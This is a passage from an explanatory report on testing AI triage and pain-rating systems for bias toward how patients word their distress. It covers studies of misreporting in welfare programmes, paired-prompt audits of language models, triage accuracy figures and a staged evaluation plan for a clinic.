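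Field evidence on distress ratings is scarce, but welfare programmes that rely on household information are a close parallel. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the score that Colombia used to decide who was poor enough for social programmes. After local officials received the scoring formula, households' scores began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off. Officials, not applicants, seem to have done much of this manipulation, so the study is better evidence of how people exploit a known formula than of how patients would behave.

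Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared what applicants to a Mexican cash programme said they owned with what officials found in their homes. Many applicants left out possessions that could have disqualified them. But some claimed goods they didn't have, apparently out of embarrassment, even though this could disqualify them. Some applicants to a programme can therefore exaggerate their need while others understate it, and discounting every report would penalise the second group for the first group's exaggeration.

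The clinic could estimate patients' thresholds from vignette ratings by people who have nothing to gain, such as former patients. Using Asha's own ratings would avoid judging her by her group, but they are easier to manipulate. A reasonable compromise is to use patients' own ratings to decide whom to examine, and to give the examination more weight than the ratings in the final ranking.

It could also check a random sample of patients. Checking only suspicious cases is riskier, because a program that looks for mismatches between words and evidence will flag Asha as well as people who exaggerate. Being flagged can harm even innocent people. The European Commission classifies software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, partly because a flag can lead to delay or suspension.

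### Paired cases

Developers can compare a system's scores for pairs of cases that differ only in tone, even though nobody has a perfect measure of Asha's pain. The ChatGPT Health test made a similar comparison between cases with and without a friend's reassuring remark.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind from 60 low-risk medical questions. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, formally and colloquially, and with and without signs of medical knowledge. Combining these versions with three question formats and three framings produced 4,320 prompts. All five models answered every question, but each gave less complete and less useful answers when the wording suggested little medical knowledge. The effect was small, between 0.08 and 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for formal English questions. A sample of the answers contained no factual errors,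 so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Xu and colleagues varied how knowledgeable the writer seemed but not how distressed, and they left out emergencies. Developers could use the same design to compare mild and strong descriptions of pain. They should vary one thing at a time, as Xu and colleagues did. Otherwise, different responses to "it's manageable" and "I can't bear it" could be due to grammar rather than the distress expressed.

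Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how irrelevant facts affect predictions of whether a psychiatric patient will need hospital care. They gave four models 50 invented patient profiles, then added up to 50 details such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. They also varied the instructions and ran everything five times, for 44,000 runs in total. Their measure of instability is

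$$\Delta = |\bar r_{\text{with extra details}} - \bar r_{\text{original}}|,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score over the five runs. The paper's summary reports that extra details made scores higher and less stable in all models. The detailed tests are less uniform, because instability grew significantly under every set of instructions only for GPT-4o mini, and under few or none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

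This measure needs two changes before it can detect expectation-driven underreporting. It ignores direction, so a system that always scores mild wording 1 point lower gets the same result as one that scores it 1 point lower half the time and 1 point higher the other half. Only the first system consistently disadvantages Asha, so developers should also report the average difference with its sign. They also need to know how much scores vary by chance. If a model's scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points, the averages of two sets of five runs will typically differ by about 2 points even when nothing has changed.

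A system could pass all these tests by ignoring what patients say, so developers also need pairs with the same tone and different facts, such as pain that wakes a patient once a month and pain that wakes her every night. To protect people like Mina, they also need pairs in which the physical facts match but one patient says the pain bothers her much less. If the clinic aims to relieve suffering, the scores in these pairs should differ.

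### Accuracy, consistency and the most urgent cases

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 emergency cases from hospital records. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other added triage rules to those instructions.

| | Instructions only | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
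| Rated less urgent than the reference level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Rated more urgent than the reference level | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Most urgent cases rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |

Both tools often underrated the patients in most danger, which is not visible in the overall figures. In these cases, the first tool was almost never wrong by more than one urgency level, while the second was wrong by at least two levels in 45.1% of them. Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, the second tool gave the same urgency level every time, whereas the first gave its most common answer in 85% of runs.

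The reference levels come from the hospital's own triage records. This matters for Asha because, if a nurse underrated a patient who played down her symptoms, a tool that repeats the mistake counts as correct. Human reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Clinicians' ratings of how well the tools communicated were almost unrelated to those from people without medical training. An AI judge's scores also correlated only weakly with the clinicians', at about 0.19 on average. The AI judge in Xu and colleagues' study did much better, matching human ratings exactly in 82% of sampled answers on their main measure, so developers should check an AI judge separately for each task.

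### Later outcomes

Patients' later outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on their words. For example, 1,000 patients who described their pain mildly and 1,000 who described it strongly might all get the same score. If 9% of the first group later need hospital admission for back problems and only 6% of the second do, the system has probably underestimated the first group.

Equal admission rates would be less informative, because admissions, like doctor's visits, depend on people seeking care, and a doctor may send a patient home because she still describes her pain mildly. Treatment also affects admissions. If Asha gets the place and recovers, she won't be admitted, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that she never needed the place. Developers should compare patients who received the same treatment, or draw lots when two patients seem equally deserving.

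Death is much harder to misrecord than pain, but death is a poor measure of pain. Someone can suffer from a bad back for decades and live as long as anyone else. Deaths may also be too rare to be useful. If 1 in 1,000 patients dies in a year, each group in the example would have one death on average. Deaths are more useful for emergency triage, but good treatment can prevent them.

### Who is missed and who loses a place?

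The most direct measure of success is the share of the worst-off people who miss out when the number of places is fixed. If $W$ is the set of people with the greatest harm and $S$ the set who get help,

$$\text{miss rate} = 1-\frac{|W\cap S|}{|W|}.$$

To estimate the correction, the clinic needs a better measure of harm than the one it uses every day. It could give patients a long interview, a physical examination and a week of sleep tracking, then have two clinicians rate the harm without seeing the system's scores. This reference measure should not rely on the same scan as the correction, because a misleading scan would bias both and make the correction look accurate.

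Suppose 1,600 people apply for 160 places, and the full assessment identifies the 160 who are worst off. These are invented results for two ways of ranking them:

| | Reports only | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off people who get a place | 96 | 112 |
| Worst-off people who miss out | 64 | 48 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 30% |

The correction reassigns 40 places. Of the 40 people who gain a place, 24 are among the worst-off, as are 8 of the 40 who lose one. The clinic should count those 8 separately, because a better average does not help them. It should also compare the average harm in the two groups. If average harm is 7.1 among those who gain a place and 5.9 among those who lose one, and treatment removes all their harm, the correction relieves 48 more points of harm in total.

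The correction may also have created a new bias while removing an old one, for example if nearly all the people who lose places speak the same first language. Checking for this can require data on ethnicity, which Article 4a may permit for this kind of audit.

### A minimal test plan

The following plan is a starting point for the pain clinic. Its sample sizes and limits are illustrative, and the clinic should set its own before seeing any results.

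| Stage | Sample | Revise the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different tone | 200 pairs, 5 runs of each version | strong wording adds more than 0.3 points on average |
| Same tone, different facts | 100 pairs, 5 runs of each version | it fails to rank the worse case higher in more than 5% of pairs |
| Incentive test | 400 volunteers | those who know the formula rate Dev's pain clearly lower |
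| Silent run | 1,600 applicants | the miss rate does not fall |
| Limited launch | 100 places on which the old and new rankings disagree | patients chosen by the new ranking benefit less |

In the first stage, if the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.2 points. For the incentive test, the clinic would explain the scoring formula to a random half of the volunteers and offer everyone a small prize for a high corrected score. A large gap between the two halves' corrected scores would mean that the clinic can't safely use the vignettes to decide who gets treatment.

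During the silent run, the clinic allocates places as before and records what the correction would have done. The sample has to be large because the worst-off are rare. With 400 applicants, only 40 would be in the worst-off tenth, and a miss rate of 30% could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,600, the margin is 7 points. Comparing both rankings on the same patients makes the estimated improvement more precise. In the invented results above, the improvement of 10 points has a margin of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinic that can't do 1,600 full assessments could assess everyone near the top of either ranking and a random sample of the rest, as long as it weights the results accordingly.

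In the limited launch, the clinic draws lots for each disputed place between a patient favoured by the old ranking and one favoured by the new. It then measures how much each patient's sleep, movement and pain improve. With about 50 treated patients favoured by each ranking, the clinic could detect only a large difference, of around 1 point or more on the pain scale. But it can also measure the effect of losing a place by comparing patients who lost the draw with those who won, since only chance separates them. The clinic should tell patients about the draw beforehand, leave urgent cases out of it, and give those who lose a date for reassessment.

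After launch, the clinic can use Dev to watch for gaming. His pain never changes, so if new applicants' ratings of it fall month after month, they have probably learned what the ratings are for. The clinic should also repeat the paired tests whenever the developer updates the underlying model, because the new version may react differently to the same words.
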